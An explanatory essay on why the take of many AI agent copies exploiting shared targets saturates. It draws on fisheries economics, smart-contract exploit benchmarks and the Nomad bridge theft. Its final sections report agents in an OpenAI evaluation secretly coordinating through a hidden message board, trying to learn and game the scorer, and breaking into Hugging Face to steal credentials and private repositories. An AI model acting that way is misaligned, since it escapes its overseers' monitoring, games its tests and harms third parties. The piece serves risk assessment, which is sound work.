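# How much many copies of one AI model can take from the same targets

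## Why the gains of many copies do not simply add up

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out, such as sending messages, placing orders or running code. Its operator can usually start many more agents on the same model. Each running agent is a *copy* (or instance). Copies share the model but may differ in their instructions, tools and information. If one copy can take value from other people through some flaw, the rest probably can too, so anyone who insures, regulates or operates such agents needs to know how much all the copies could take together. Multiplying one copy's gain by the number of copies often gives far too high an estimate, because the copies draw on the same limited supply.

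Suppose 200 accounts hold $10,000 each and share one flaw, which lets a copy empty any account it uses the flaw on. The copies then have an *exploit*, a repeatable way of taking value from a target through a flaw in its code, rules, prices or judgement. A *target* is one thing the exploit works on, here one account. The *pool* is all the value the exploit can reach across all targets at a given time, here 200 × $10,000 = $2 million. Each copy has time for four attempts and picks its accounts at random. A copy with no competitors takes 4 × $10,000 = $40,000, its *lone gain*. The *naive sum* is the number of copies multiplied by the lone gain. For 1,000 copies it is $40 million, twenty times the pool.

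What the copies actually remove from the accounts is their *total take*. Write *n* for the number of copies, *g* for the lone gain and *V* for the pool. If the copies do not help one another and no new money arrives, then

total take ≤ the smaller of *n* × *g* and *V*.

The two limits meet at 50 copies. Beyond that point the naive sum keeps climbing and the ceiling stays where it is.

| Copies | Naive sum | Most they can take together | Most they can take per copy, on average |
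|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 50 | $2 million | $2 million | $40,000 |
| 200 | $8 million | $2 million | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | $40 million | $2 million | $2,000 |

The real total starts to fall below the naive sum before the naive sum reaches this ceiling, and the gap grows gradually. A second copy that picks at random finds 196 of the 200 accounts still full, so it can expect 98 percent of what a lone copy gains, or $39,200. Later copies find fewer full accounts, until an extra copy adds almost nothing. This levelling off of the total as the number of copies grows is called *saturation*.

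How soon the gains stop adding up depends on overlap, the degree to which copies find or attack the same targets. Fifty copies that divide the list of accounts among themselves can empty the whole $2 million pool. A thousand copies that all try the same four accounts and then stop take $40,000 between them, no more than one copy would have taken alone. The total for 1,000 copies may therefore lie anywhere from $40,000 to $2 million, far below 1,000 times what one copy takes, which is $40 million.

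### Three kinds of target

Real targets are less uniform than these accounts. Some are vulnerable counterparties, people or programs that a copy deals with and can lead into a bad bargain, such as a shop's automated refund assistant that pays anyone with a plausible story. Others are arbitrage opportunities, which are gaps between two prices for the same thing. If a token sells for $100 on one exchange and $103 on another, a trader can buy on the first, sell on the second and keep the difference until such trades close the gap. Others are unpatched systems, machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix for a known flaw, such as a small firm's file server that still runs last year's software.

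Targets differ in whether one copy's gains leave less for the others. Once a copy empties an account, the others can take nothing from it, but the refund assistant may pay a second caller as readily as the first, and two intruders can each copy the same file. The ceiling of $2 million therefore depends on the assumption that whatever one copy takes is no longer available to the rest, and the estimate has to include a test of that assumption.

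### The pool as a common-pool resource

Economists worked out much of this problem by studying fisheries. In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. According to Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, he found that catches had not risen for years although the number of fishermen and traps had grown substantially. The lobster fishery was the clearest case.

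*The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) argues that most of what people called overexploitation reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no revenue beyond the cost of fishing. A fisherman deciding whether to join compares his costs with the average catch per boat. He has no reason to ask how much his boat adds to the whole fleet's catch, which may be very little. Boats therefore keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing and no rent is left. Nobody can stop them because nobody owns the fishing ground. This condition, in which anyone may draw on the pool and nobody can limit the total effort, is called *open access*.

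The same reasoning applies to the accounts if each copy costs its operator $1,000 to run. If 1,000 copies empty a $2 million pool and share it equally on average, each brings in $2,000. Another operator then starts one more copy for a profit of nearly $1,000, though the total take does not grow. Adding copies stays profitable until there are 2,000 of them, when the average take has fallen to $1,000 and the operators have together spent $2 million to take $2 million. Gordon's equations also let the fish stock respond to the catch, which matters once new targets keep arriving.

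Garrett Hardin's phrase "the tragedy of the commons" made the problem famous in 1968, although Parent and colleagues note that he apparently did not connect his thesis with the earlier work on fisheries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the idea more exact in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). She defined a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system so large that keeping users out is costly, though not impossible. She distinguished the system from the units that users take from it. Many boats can share a fishing ground, but "the fish harvested by one boat are not there for someone else."

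In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) distinguished this kind of resource from three others. She classified goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by how much one person's use reduces what remains for others, treating both as matters of degree. A fishery ranks high on both. Knowledge is just as hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others, so it is a public good.

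An exploit belongs partly to each class. The method is knowledge, so a thousand copies can apply it as well as one until somebody repairs the flaw. The money it reaches is a common pool. Adding up what each copy could take alone therefore overstates the total, because the money does not increase with the number of copies using the method.

The fishing analogy is limited as a way to judge harm. Ostrom confined her analysis to users whose actions have little effect on people outside the resource, whereas an exploit takes money that belongs to those people. In the laboratory experiments she describes, isolated and anonymous participants overharvested a shared resource, and simply letting them talk reduced the overharvesting and raised their joint payoff. That result would benefit a fishing village, but if copies behaved likewise, their operators would keep more of what they took and the victims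 would be no better off.

### Congestion games

Gordon's argument is about how much effort a pool attracts, and less about where that effort goes when there are 200 separate targets. Game theorists model this with the congestion game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each player picks some resources from a common list, and what a player gets from each one depends on how many others picked it. The usual example is drivers choosing between roads.

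A model closely related to Rosenthal's fits the case of copies well. In *Congestion games with player-specific payoff functions* (1996), Igal Milchtaich studied games in which all players choose from the same set of strategies and a strategy's payoff falls as more players choose it. He proved that every such game has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks a single strategy and no player gains by switching alone.

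With the 200 accounts, no copy gains by moving an attempt if the attempts are spread evenly. A thousand copies make 4,000 attempts, or 20 per account. If every copy that tries an account is equally likely to get there first, each attempt is worth $10,000 ÷ 20 = $500 on average, and a copy's four attempts are worth $2,000. An attempt moved to a different account would be the twenty-first there and worth only about $476. If one account held $30,000 instead, it would draw about 60 attempts, three times as many as each of the others.

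Real copies might not reach this even spread. In Rosenthal's original model, where every player values a given resource alike, players who switch one at a time to something better must eventually settle. Milchtaich found that when crowding affects players differently, such switching can cycle, although some sequence of switches always leads to an equilibrium. Neither result covers players who all move at once. If a thousand copies notice the same neglected account and all switch to it, they crowd that account instead. The copies take the most when they are evenly spread, so a cautious upper bound can start from an even spread without claiming that it will happen.

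*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026), a theory paper on how much market structure an investor with limited computing power can learn, models traders crowding into one signal as a congestion game, in which each trader who follows the signal lowers its value to the others. Copies of one AI model pursuing the same arbitrage are in almost exactly the same situation.

### What is different about identical copies

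A fishing fleet takes years to build. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software-based AI systems are easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of instances. An operator with enough computing power could go from one copy to a thousand without the slow growth that Gordon saw on Prince Edward Island, so saturation may set in almost from the start.

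Copies can also learn exploits from one another. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a cyberattack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used file names in a compromised internal package manager as a hidden message board, and some picked up exploits that others had posted there. Anderson thinks misbehaviour could become common to many copies either by spreading from agent to agent or because some feature of their shared environment triggers it in all of them. It is still unclear how much the misbehaviour spread between agents in this attack. Anderson thinks the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off its monitoring for these evaluations.

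The same incident also shows how the naive sum could be too low. The board helped agents carry out an attack in which they might otherwise have failed. If copies share useful methods, each can gain more than an isolated copy would, and the naive sum could fall short of the total take while the pool is still large. The size of this effect is uncertain too. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which swarms of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents did for the same number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), but he expects coordination to help more in real attacks. It is safer to measure the lone gain with a copy that already has whatever information the others would have given it.

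Copies that share a model and see the same information are also likely to rank targets alike, and would then go after the same targets more often than copies that pick at random. Hammond and colleagues list homogeneity and correlated failures among the risks of systems with many agents. This gives the idea some support, but correlated misbehaviour differs from a shared ranking of targets, and Anderson's incidents do not settle the question either. Different instructions and the randomness in how models produce text make the copies' choices less alike. Strong overlap lowers the estimated take, so assuming it without testing may set the bound too low.

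### Victims' loss, total take and net take

Published figures on thefts and exploits may refer to any of three amounts. The *victims' loss* is how much worse off the victims are in total. The *total take* is what the copies remove from the targets. The *net take* is the total take minus what the copies spend to get it, including what they spend competing with each other.

The attackers' profit can be small even when the victims lose a lot. Suppose each owner of an emptied account spends a further $3,000 on investigation and repair, and each copy still costs $1,000. Once the pool is empty, the copies have taken $2 million and the victims have lost $2.6 million. After paying for the copies, the attackers keep $1.95 million if they used 50 copies, $1 million if they used 1,000, and nothing if they used 2,000. The victims' loss is the same in all three cases.

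The gap between what a copy gains and what its victims lose also varies with the kind of target. An intruder may sell the files from an unpatched server for much less than the owner pays to clean it up. In a simple arbitrage, the loss is closer to the gain and falls on whoever traded at the outdated price. A bond that an operator forfeits if a copy is caught is meant to deter, so its size should depend on what the copy or its operator stands to gain, while a reserve for compensating victims should depend on what they lose.

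The estimate starts with the size of the pool, then whether one copy's gain leaves less for the next, and then how often the copies go after the same targets. Together these give the total take at a single moment. Subtracting the cost of running the copies and of their racing each other gives the net take. An estimate over time also includes refill, repair and detection. Which version of the estimate applies depends on whether the copies are judged to act as rivals or as one. The last step is to account for bonds and reserves.

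## Measuring what there is to take

The pool is the total amount the exploit can reach across every target it works on, minus whatever an attacker could not turn into money and keep. The exploit may reach less than a target holds. For example, a refund assistant that is easy to exploit exposes the shop's refund budget but probably not its bank account. The figure needs a date because balances and prices change and targets get patched.

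The subtraction usually takes the most work. A stolen token is worth only what buyers will pay for the whole haul, which in a thin market may be very little. Many decentralised exchanges, programs that swap one token for another without a broker, hold a reserve of each currency and set prices so that the product of the two reserves stays constant. If the reserves hold *x* tokens and *y* dollars, someone who sells *s* tokens receives, before fees,

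*y* × *s* ÷ (*x* + *s*) dollars.

If a copy of the model steals 900,000 tokens quoted at $1 each, and the only exchange that trades them holds 100,000 tokens and $100,000, selling them brings in $90,000 rather than $900,000. A second copy that then sells another 900,000 tokens gets less than $5,000, even if it took them from a different victim.

Banks can also take money back. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, explain that a thief with a stolen password finds it very hard to empty an account, because the victim can dispute the transfer. Thieves therefore need mules, people who accept the fraudulent transfer into their own accounts and send the money on in a payment that can't be reversed. The supply of mules may limit how much thieves can take more than the supply of passwords does.

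An exchange or a token's issuer may freeze stolen funds before the thief can spend them. A forecast of the likely take can discount the funds by the chance of a freeze, but an upper bound should include any funds an attacker might keep.

### Adding up the money in SCONE-bench

Smart contracts make most of these steps possible. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that handles trades, loans and transfers automatically. Anyone can see what it holds, and a flaw in its code can let an attacker withdraw the money directly. In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench to test how much AI agents could steal from such contracts. The benchmark, built in a project of the research training programme MATS and the Anthropic Fellows programme, contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

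For each contract, the researchers run a copy of the blockchain, as it stood at a chosen moment, on an isolated machine, so no real money moves. The agent gets the contract's code and balances, programming tools and an hour to write a working exploit. It starts with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, Ether or BNB. An attempt succeeds if the agent ends with at least 0.1 units more than it started with. The researchers convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

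Since only Ether or BNB counts, an agent that steals an obscure token has to sell it on the simulated exchanges at whatever price it can get. The dollar figures therefore account for thin markets, but they do not account for frozen funds. Few real thieves start with a million Ether, although attackers can often borrow large sums for the length of a single transaction.

Xiao and colleagues gave ten models eight attempts at each contract. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts, and the simulated thefts came to $550.1 million. Some models' training data may have included accounts of the older attacks, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. In those contracts, the models exploited 19 flaws, worth at most $4.6 million.

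Two of the 19 flaws account for 92 percent of that sum. The other 17 total about $370,000, an average of about $22,000 each. Xiao and colleagues found that, among 48 contracts exploited since the start of 2025, the revenue from an exploit depended on how much money the contract held at the time. It had little to do with the complexity of the code or the time since its release. Anyone measuring a pool can therefore start with the richest targets, without first judging which code is hardest to attack.

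The $550.1 million is not the size of any one pool, because it adds up balances from different dates over five years and covers many unrelated flaws. No attacker could have found all that money available on one day, and the pool for a single exploit consists only of the contracts that share one flaw.

Multiplying such a total by the number of copies would also be a mistake, because copies on the real blockchain could take each balance only once. In the tests, every attempt ran on a fresh simulation with the balances restored, so all 80 attempts on a contract could have emptied it. The $4.6 million includes only the largest sum that any agent took through each flaw. Multiplying it by a thousand copies would give $4.6 billion, which is more than anyone had deposited in the contracts.

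### Searching for unknown flaws

SCONE-bench contains only contracts with a known flaw, so it can't be used to estimate what a search costs when most contracts have no flaw to find. In October 2025 Xiao and colleagues therefore ran two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on recent contracts with no known vulnerabilities, again in simulation. They started from every contract that had appeared on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, in the previous six months, and narrowed the list in stages.

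| Requirement | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Released between April 1 and October 1, 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the common ERC-20 standard for tokens | 73,542 |
| Somebody traded the token in September | 39,000 |
| Source code is public | 23,500 |
| At least $1,000 available on decentralised exchanges | 2,849 |

The last requirement removes contracts whose tokens an attacker could hardly sell. Some of the other requirements are only for convenience, and a contract with unpublished code may still hold plenty of money. The results therefore apply to 2,849 contracts and do not show how much an attacker could take from the rest of the blockchain.

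Each model made one attempt per contract, and both found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One was in a function that should only have estimated a user's rewards but also credited tokens to the caller. The other let anyone collect certain fees meant for a token's creator. Running GPT-5 on the whole list cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which leaves a profit of $218.

If the first pass had really taken the money, for a profit of $218, a second, identical pass would cost another $3,476 and find the same two flaws with no money left to take. The two passes together would take $3,694 and cost $6,952, a loss of $3,258. To break even on its own, the second pass would have to find new flaws worth $3,476, nearly as much as the first pass found in total.

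A second pass might find something new, because a model does not work exactly the same way every time. But Xiao and colleagues report that on SCONE-bench, repeated attempts add less for recent frontier models than they did for models from a year earlier. They attribute this to newer models finding the best approach in fewer tries. If that also holds for unknown flaws, which they did not test, a second pass by a strong model would probably add little.

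Cheaper searches could still make more contracts worth attacking. When a pass costs $1.22 per contract, an attacker has reason to skip contracts that hold only a few dollars. At a tenth of that cost, more of them become worth trying. Each adds little money, so this matters most where there are very many such contracts.

### Better models reach more targets

In the SCONE-bench problem FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw. Opus 4.5 systematically looked for other contracts with the flaw and attacked many of them. For example, an agent can drain every exchange reserve that holds a vulnerable token, while a less thorough agent would stop after the first. A test that records only success or failure would have given both models the same score.

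If an insurer had tested GPT-5 and set the pool at $1.12 million, that estimate would have been too low by more than two-thirds for a fleet of Opus 4.5 copies. It could be too low for GPT-5 as well, since another copy might have tried the contracts that the first one missed. A better model increases the pool because it finds more of the targets. It is safer to measure the pool with the strongest model available, combine the targets from several runs, and measure again when a stronger model appears.

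More recent tests show how quickly such a figure can go out of date. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 test of Anthropic's models on a new version of SCONE-bench, which uses 12 exploits that became public after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model, and was the only one to exploit all 12 flaws.

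The $15 million gap reflects a difference between the models, because they were all tested on the same contracts. The rise from $4.6 million to $35 million is harder to interpret, since the new contracts may have held more money. Cheng and colleagues found that revenue had been doubling every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. That pace cannot last long on a fixed set of 12 contracts. Once a model exploits every flaw, it can only gain by taking more through each one, and the contracts hold a limited amount of money.

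A second benchmark from 2026 also shows how much the total taken depends on a few large targets. In *CYBERCHAINBENCH*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 past thefts after telling them the type and location of each flaw. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at an average cost of $2.39 per case. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, took less than half as much, $25.3 million, although the two models captured almost the same average share of the original thief's profit, 43.7 and 43.3 percent.

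Evidence also suggests that agents are much less capable without such help. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) collected 22 thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested had already been released. Five combinations of model and software tools each attempted all 22 thefts. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent in a separate detection test identified 65 percent of the flaws.

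This result does not directly contradict the other two. Peng and colleagues made the agents look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, with no hints. They also tested earlier models than Mythos Preview. But the result is a good reason not to treat a benchmark total as a forecast of what unaided copies would steal. For an upper bound I would still use the higher figures, because a human attacker could give the copies the same help that other researchers did.

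### A pool that nobody can see

Phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to obtain passwords, leaves no public ledger from which to calculate a total. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, model it as a fishery and deliberately put no value on the pool of money that phishers could reach. They do estimate how much Americans lose to phishing in a year, but that figure excludes the money that phishers could reach but don't take.

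Their calculation has four factors:

165 million internet users × 0.37 percent × ½ × $200 ≈ $61 million a year.

The 0.37 percent is the share of users who type a password into a phishing site each year. It comes from two studies that measured behaviour directly, one through a browser toolbar and the other through visitor counts at phishing sites. Herley and Florêncio assume that half of these users have their accounts compromised, since some change their password in time and some banks stop the transfer. The $200 is the median loss reported by victims in a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner. Herley and Florêncio warn that their result could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

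Even so, it is about a fiftieth of the figure based on Gartner's survey, in which 2.18 percent of people said they had been victims and the average loss was $886 per victim. Applying each rate and each loss to the same 165 million users shows where the gap comes from.

| Share of users who lose money | At the median loss of $200 | At the average loss of $886 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.185 percent (half of 0.37) | $61 million | $270 million |
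| 2.18 percent (survey) | $719 million | $3.2 billion |

The difference in victim rates accounts for a factor of nearly 12, and the choice between average and median for another 4.4. Surveys can overstate the victim rate because victims are more likely to respond. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, calculate that if victims are five times as likely to respond as other people, the estimated rate is about five times too high. False answers can also inflate the rate. If a crime affects 1 percent of people and another 1 percent habitually make things up, up to half of the reported cases may be invented.

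The average loss is even easier to distort. People can't report a loss below zero, but they can exaggerate without limit, so the errors do not cancel out. In a survey of 1,000 people representing a population of 200 million, every dollar claimed adds $200,000 to the national total, and one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. An estimate can also be based on very few actual victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one survey of 4,000 people included only three phishing victims.

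Using the median avoids the exaggerated claims, but it also leaves out large losses that really happened. Blockchain thefts show how much this can matter, because their profits are on record. Huang and colleagues give a median of $49,000 and an average of $2.1 million for 539 thefts. Multiplying the median by the number of thefts gives about $26 million, while the true total is $1.1 billion. Phishing losses may be less concentrated in a few large cases, but the surveys are too unreliable to show whether they are. The $61 million figure is a useful correction to the survey figure but a poor upper bound. Bank records of actual transfers would narrow the range far more than another survey.

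### Common errors

Probably the easiest mistake is to treat a target's face value as the amount an attacker can get. Herley and Florêncio cite a study that added up the balances of supposedly stolen accounts on underground markets and reached $54 million over seven months. The balances were the sellers' claims, and the researchers could not see whether anyone bought the accounts or emptied them. Their *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* questions reports that stolen credentials sell in bulk for pennies on the dollar. If those prices are real, the buyers evidently expect to collect far less than the balance.

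Sampling targets at random can go wrong in the other direction. The largest theft in Huang and colleagues' collection of 541 brought in $513 million, nearly half the total. A random sample of 100 thefts would miss it more than four times out of five. To handle a similar problem in measuring wealth, the US Survey of Consumer Finances adds a separate sample of very rich households to its general one. A pool can be measured in a similar way, by checking every large target and sampling only the small ones.

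An old snapshot can be wrong by just as much. The first flaw found in the search of 2,849 contracts was worth about $2,500 in October 2025, but it could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the exchanges held more money. While the researchers were arranging a rescue, an anonymous well-meaning hacker recovered the funds and returned them. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A bound that has to hold for several months should use the highest balances the targets are likely to reach in that time, even if they are nearly empty when measured.

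## Checking whether one copy's gain leaves less for the next

The size of the pool limits the total take only if the gains are *rival*, meaning that whatever one copy gains leaves less for the others. The test is to let one copy use the exploit on a target until it can get nothing more, then start a second identical copy on the same target and see what the second copy can still get.

The second copy has to start from the state in which the first one left the target. SCONE-bench restored the balances before every attempt, which makes for a fair comparison of models but would make any gain look repeatable. A second copy may also fail through bad luck, so the tester needs a comparison group of copies that attack an untouched version of the target. Averages over many runs then give a ratio:

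*r* = what a copy adds to the total on a used target ÷ what a copy takes from a fresh one.

Suppose a fresh target yields $10,000 and each further copy adds the fraction *r* of what the copy before it added. The total from one target is then

$10,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …), with one term for each copy.

If *r* is below 1, the total cannot exceed $10,000 ÷ (1 − *r*), however many copies run. For *r* = 0.3, that limit is about $14,300. If *r* is 1, the total equals the naive sum. Real gains may not shrink by a constant fraction, so running a third and a fourth copy is better than relying on the formula.

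| Class of gain | Ratio *r* | Example | How the total grows as copies arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rival | 0 | Money in an account | Reaches the balance and stops |
| Partly rival | Between 0 and 1 | Control of a computer; a victim who may pay twice | Rises by less each time and levels off above the first copy's gain |
| Non-rival | 1 | Information that every copy can duplicate | Rises in proportion to the number of copies, if each copy's gain counts separately |
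| Expanding | Above 1, counting newly opened targets | Access that opens further targets | Can rise faster than the number of copies until no new targets remain |

### The Nomad bridge theft

The theft from Nomad in August 2022 is the clearest case of many people taking from one target where each dollar taken left a dollar less for the others. Nomad was a bridge, a service that lets people use tokens from one blockchain on another. A bridge locks the original tokens in a smart contract and issues substitutes on the other chain, so a lot of money sits in one place. An upgrade in June 2022 introduced a flaw that made the contract treat every withdrawal request as valid.

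*The Nomad Bridge Hack* (Behnke, 2022) dates the first thefts to 21:32 UTC on August 1. Four transactions in the same block, a batch that a blockchain records together, each removed 100 wrapped bitcoin, a token that represents bitcoin. Anyone can read such transactions, and others soon found that they could repeat one with their own address as the recipient, without understanding the code. Within hours, 960 transactions had reduced the bridge's balance from $190.74 million to $1,794. Blockworks' *Nomad Token Bridge Raided for $190M in ‘Frenzied Free-For-All’* puts the remainder at less than $12,000. Both figures are less than 0.01% of the original balance.

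Reports of who took the money seem to conflict. In The Block's *Nomad's $190 million bridge exploit drew hacking feeding frenzy of 300 addresses*, the security firm PeckShield said that the hacker who discovered the flaw quickly took nearly $95 million. PeckShield also said that more than 300 addresses were involved and that 41 of them received $152 million, or 80 percent of the total. One person can hold many addresses, which are accounts on the blockchain.

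Rekt's *Nomad Bridge* splits the $95 million among three addresses, with $47 million, $40 million and $8 million respectively. CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* lists the same three addresses with $47.5 million, $39 million and $8 million. PeckShield's first taker is therefore probably the three addresses combined. One person may have controlled all three, but the lists do not establish that.

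The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase classed 88 percent of the addresses as copycats and put their take at $88 million. That leaves about $102 million for the other 12 percent, which is consistent with $95 million going to the three largest. TRM Labs' *Key Suspect in $190M Nomad Bridge Exploit Extradited to the United States* also gives $88 million, but as the amount traced to wallets that laundered money instead of returning it. Some copycats returned the money, and some of the launderers may have been among the first thieves, so neither figure confirms the other.

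Sources also differ on the number of addresses. *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024), a paper on defending bridges, gives the most careful count. Its detection software flagged 962 transactions that sent assets to 561 addresses. The paper reports that these matched a separate list exactly. PeckShield's "more than 300" came a day after the theft and was probably incomplete. Combining the 561 addresses with PeckShield's amounts roughly shows how unequal the takes were.

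| Addresses | Amount taken together | Average per address |
|---|---|---|
| The three largest | $95 million | $32 million |
| The next 38 | $57 million | $1.5 million |
| The other 520 | $38 million | $73,000 |

None of these averages shows what one address would have taken alone, because each was competing with the rest. Rekt points out that a more sophisticated attacker could have drained the whole bridge single-handedly. A capable attacker's lone gain was therefore about $190 million, and the naive sum for 561 of them is $107 billion. The actual total was the bridge's balance, about $190 million. The 558 smaller addresses took the half that the three largest had left, but they would have added nothing if the first thief had emptied the bridge.

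This limit applies to AI copies with little adjustment, since it depends on the contract, not on who makes the withdrawals. The unequal shares probably do not carry over, because the Nomad takers ranged from skilled hackers to people copying and pasting, while copies of one model would have similar skills.

In the rivalry test, the first copy has to take everything it can before the second one starts. Otherwise the test would have given the wrong answer here. Many wallets withdrew exactly $202,440 in USDC, a token worth one dollar, because they had copied the amount along with the rest of the transaction. *SoK* (2025), a review of thefts from bridges, notes that many attackers repeated fixed amounts although the flaw allowed much larger withdrawals. A tester who ran two such copycats would have seen each gain $202,440 and concluded that the gain was non-rival. But CertiK's breakdown of the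 stolen tokens includes $87.42 million in USDC, enough for 431 withdrawals of that size, so the 432nd copycat would have received less.

Part of the money came back. PeckShield identified six addresses of ethical hackers, who had taken about $8.2 million to protect it. Others also returned funds, and OCCRP's *U.S. Crypto Firm Offers Hackers Bounty After Crypto Heist* reports more than $32 million returned from 86 addresses. According to Behnke, the total was over $33 million by August 15, which left about $157 million missing. Lowering an upper bound in the hope of similar returns would be unwise, because they depended on who happened to join in.

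The owners' losses could also exceed the balance. Rekt reports that the value deposited on Moonbeam, one of the linked blockchains, fell from $300 million to $135 million after the theft. Adding that drop to the $190 million would count some money twice, because the substitutes on Moonbeam had lost the tokens that backed them. Some depositors may also have moved their money elsewhere, which would not be a loss.

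### Rivalry on one target and on thousands

Nomad was a single large target, but a more recent series of thefts took money from thousands of small ones. In late July and early August 2026, thieves drained about 1,816 bitcoin, worth nearly $116 million, from owners who stored their coins with Coldcard, a device meant to keep them especially safe. Fortune (2026) reports four waves of thefts that affected more than 5,200 addresses, an average of about $22,000 per address.

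A thief who returned to an emptied address would get nothing, so the gain is as rival as it was at Nomad. But thieves in the later waves took money from other addresses. A tester who sent the second copy to a fresh address would see it gain about as much as the first, and might wrongly classify the exploit as non-rival. That result would only show that the copies had not yet run out of targets. To test rivalry, the tester has to send the second copy to the address that the first one emptied.

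### Control of a computer and victims who pay twice

Control of a computer is harder to classify, because a second intruder can gain by pushing out the first. Some malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency removes competing miners, since two miners on one machine have to share its processor. Suppose a hijacked computer earns $3 a day for whoever controls it, and its owner will clean it after 300 days. A copy that keeps it for the whole period makes $900. If a second copy takes over after 100 days, the first makes $300 and the second makes $600. The second copy's gain is two-thirds of what a lone copy would make, but the total is still $900, so *r* is 0. The tester therefore has to subtract the first copy's loss from the second copy's gain.

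AI agents can sabotage one another too. Anderson mentions an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents with conflicting goals did this with self-replicating malware, though they were fighting over a shared codebase rather than stolen money.

Control of a machine is only partly rival when intruders want different things from it. One may mine cryptocurrency while another sends spam through the machine's internet connection, and each loses little to the other. Identical copies with the same instructions are likely to want the same thing, so control should be more rival among them than among human criminals. Giving the copies different jobs would reduce this rivalry.

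In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a firm's files and demand money to unlock them. Several groups sometimes attack the same firm, often because it has not fixed the weakness that let the first group in. A second demand can succeed, but the firm may have less money left, better backups or less faith that paying will help.

Suppose 40 percent of firms pay a first demand of $100,000, and 10 percent pay a second group that demands $60,000. The first attack brings in an average of $40,000 per firm and the second $6,000, so *r* is 0.15. If later attacks shrink in the same proportion, the total levels off at about $47,000 per firm. These numbers are invented, but an insurer could replace them with figures from its own claims records. The ceiling for each firm is the most it could pay over all attacks, not the size of its first payment.

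To tell whether *r* is high, researchers would have to compare what attackers collect from previously attacked firms with what they collect from similar firms that nobody has attacked yet. A high share of repeat victims is not enough, because firms with weak security are more likely to suffer both a first and a second attack, and the second may bring in nothing. Surveys of victims would also have the response problems that distort estimates of phishing losses.

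### The Hugging Face incident

Copying information doesn't remove the original, so a second copy of the model can gain as much as the first. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to the case of many copies of one model than any of the thefts are, and the agents gained mostly information. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of their behaviour. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research.

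OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel, supposedly isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the hidden message board on their shared package server. Between July 8 and July 13 these agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

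Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not trust this shortcut, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

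The fear was unfounded because OpenAI had not implemented the check. The agents could have passed just by submitting the flags they had calculated. This gain was fully non-rival, because one agent's passing score would not have lowered another's and the same method would have worked for all 1,200.

Once an agent posted a discovery, any of the others could use it. On July 10 one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next morning the same agent found a way to read private data on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in, raising the share taking part from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. OpenAI's technical report describes agents in separate evaluations reusing a credential that others had recovered. They also downloaded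 four private code repositories, which left the originals in place for anyone who came later.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others, and a lone copy has no reason to do that.

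By July 13, the 1,200 agents had found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, so we can't conclude that 1,200 agents gained 1,200 times as much as one. Duplicate discoveries also add little within a group. If one operator's thousand copies all download the same repository, the operator has one repository's worth of information.

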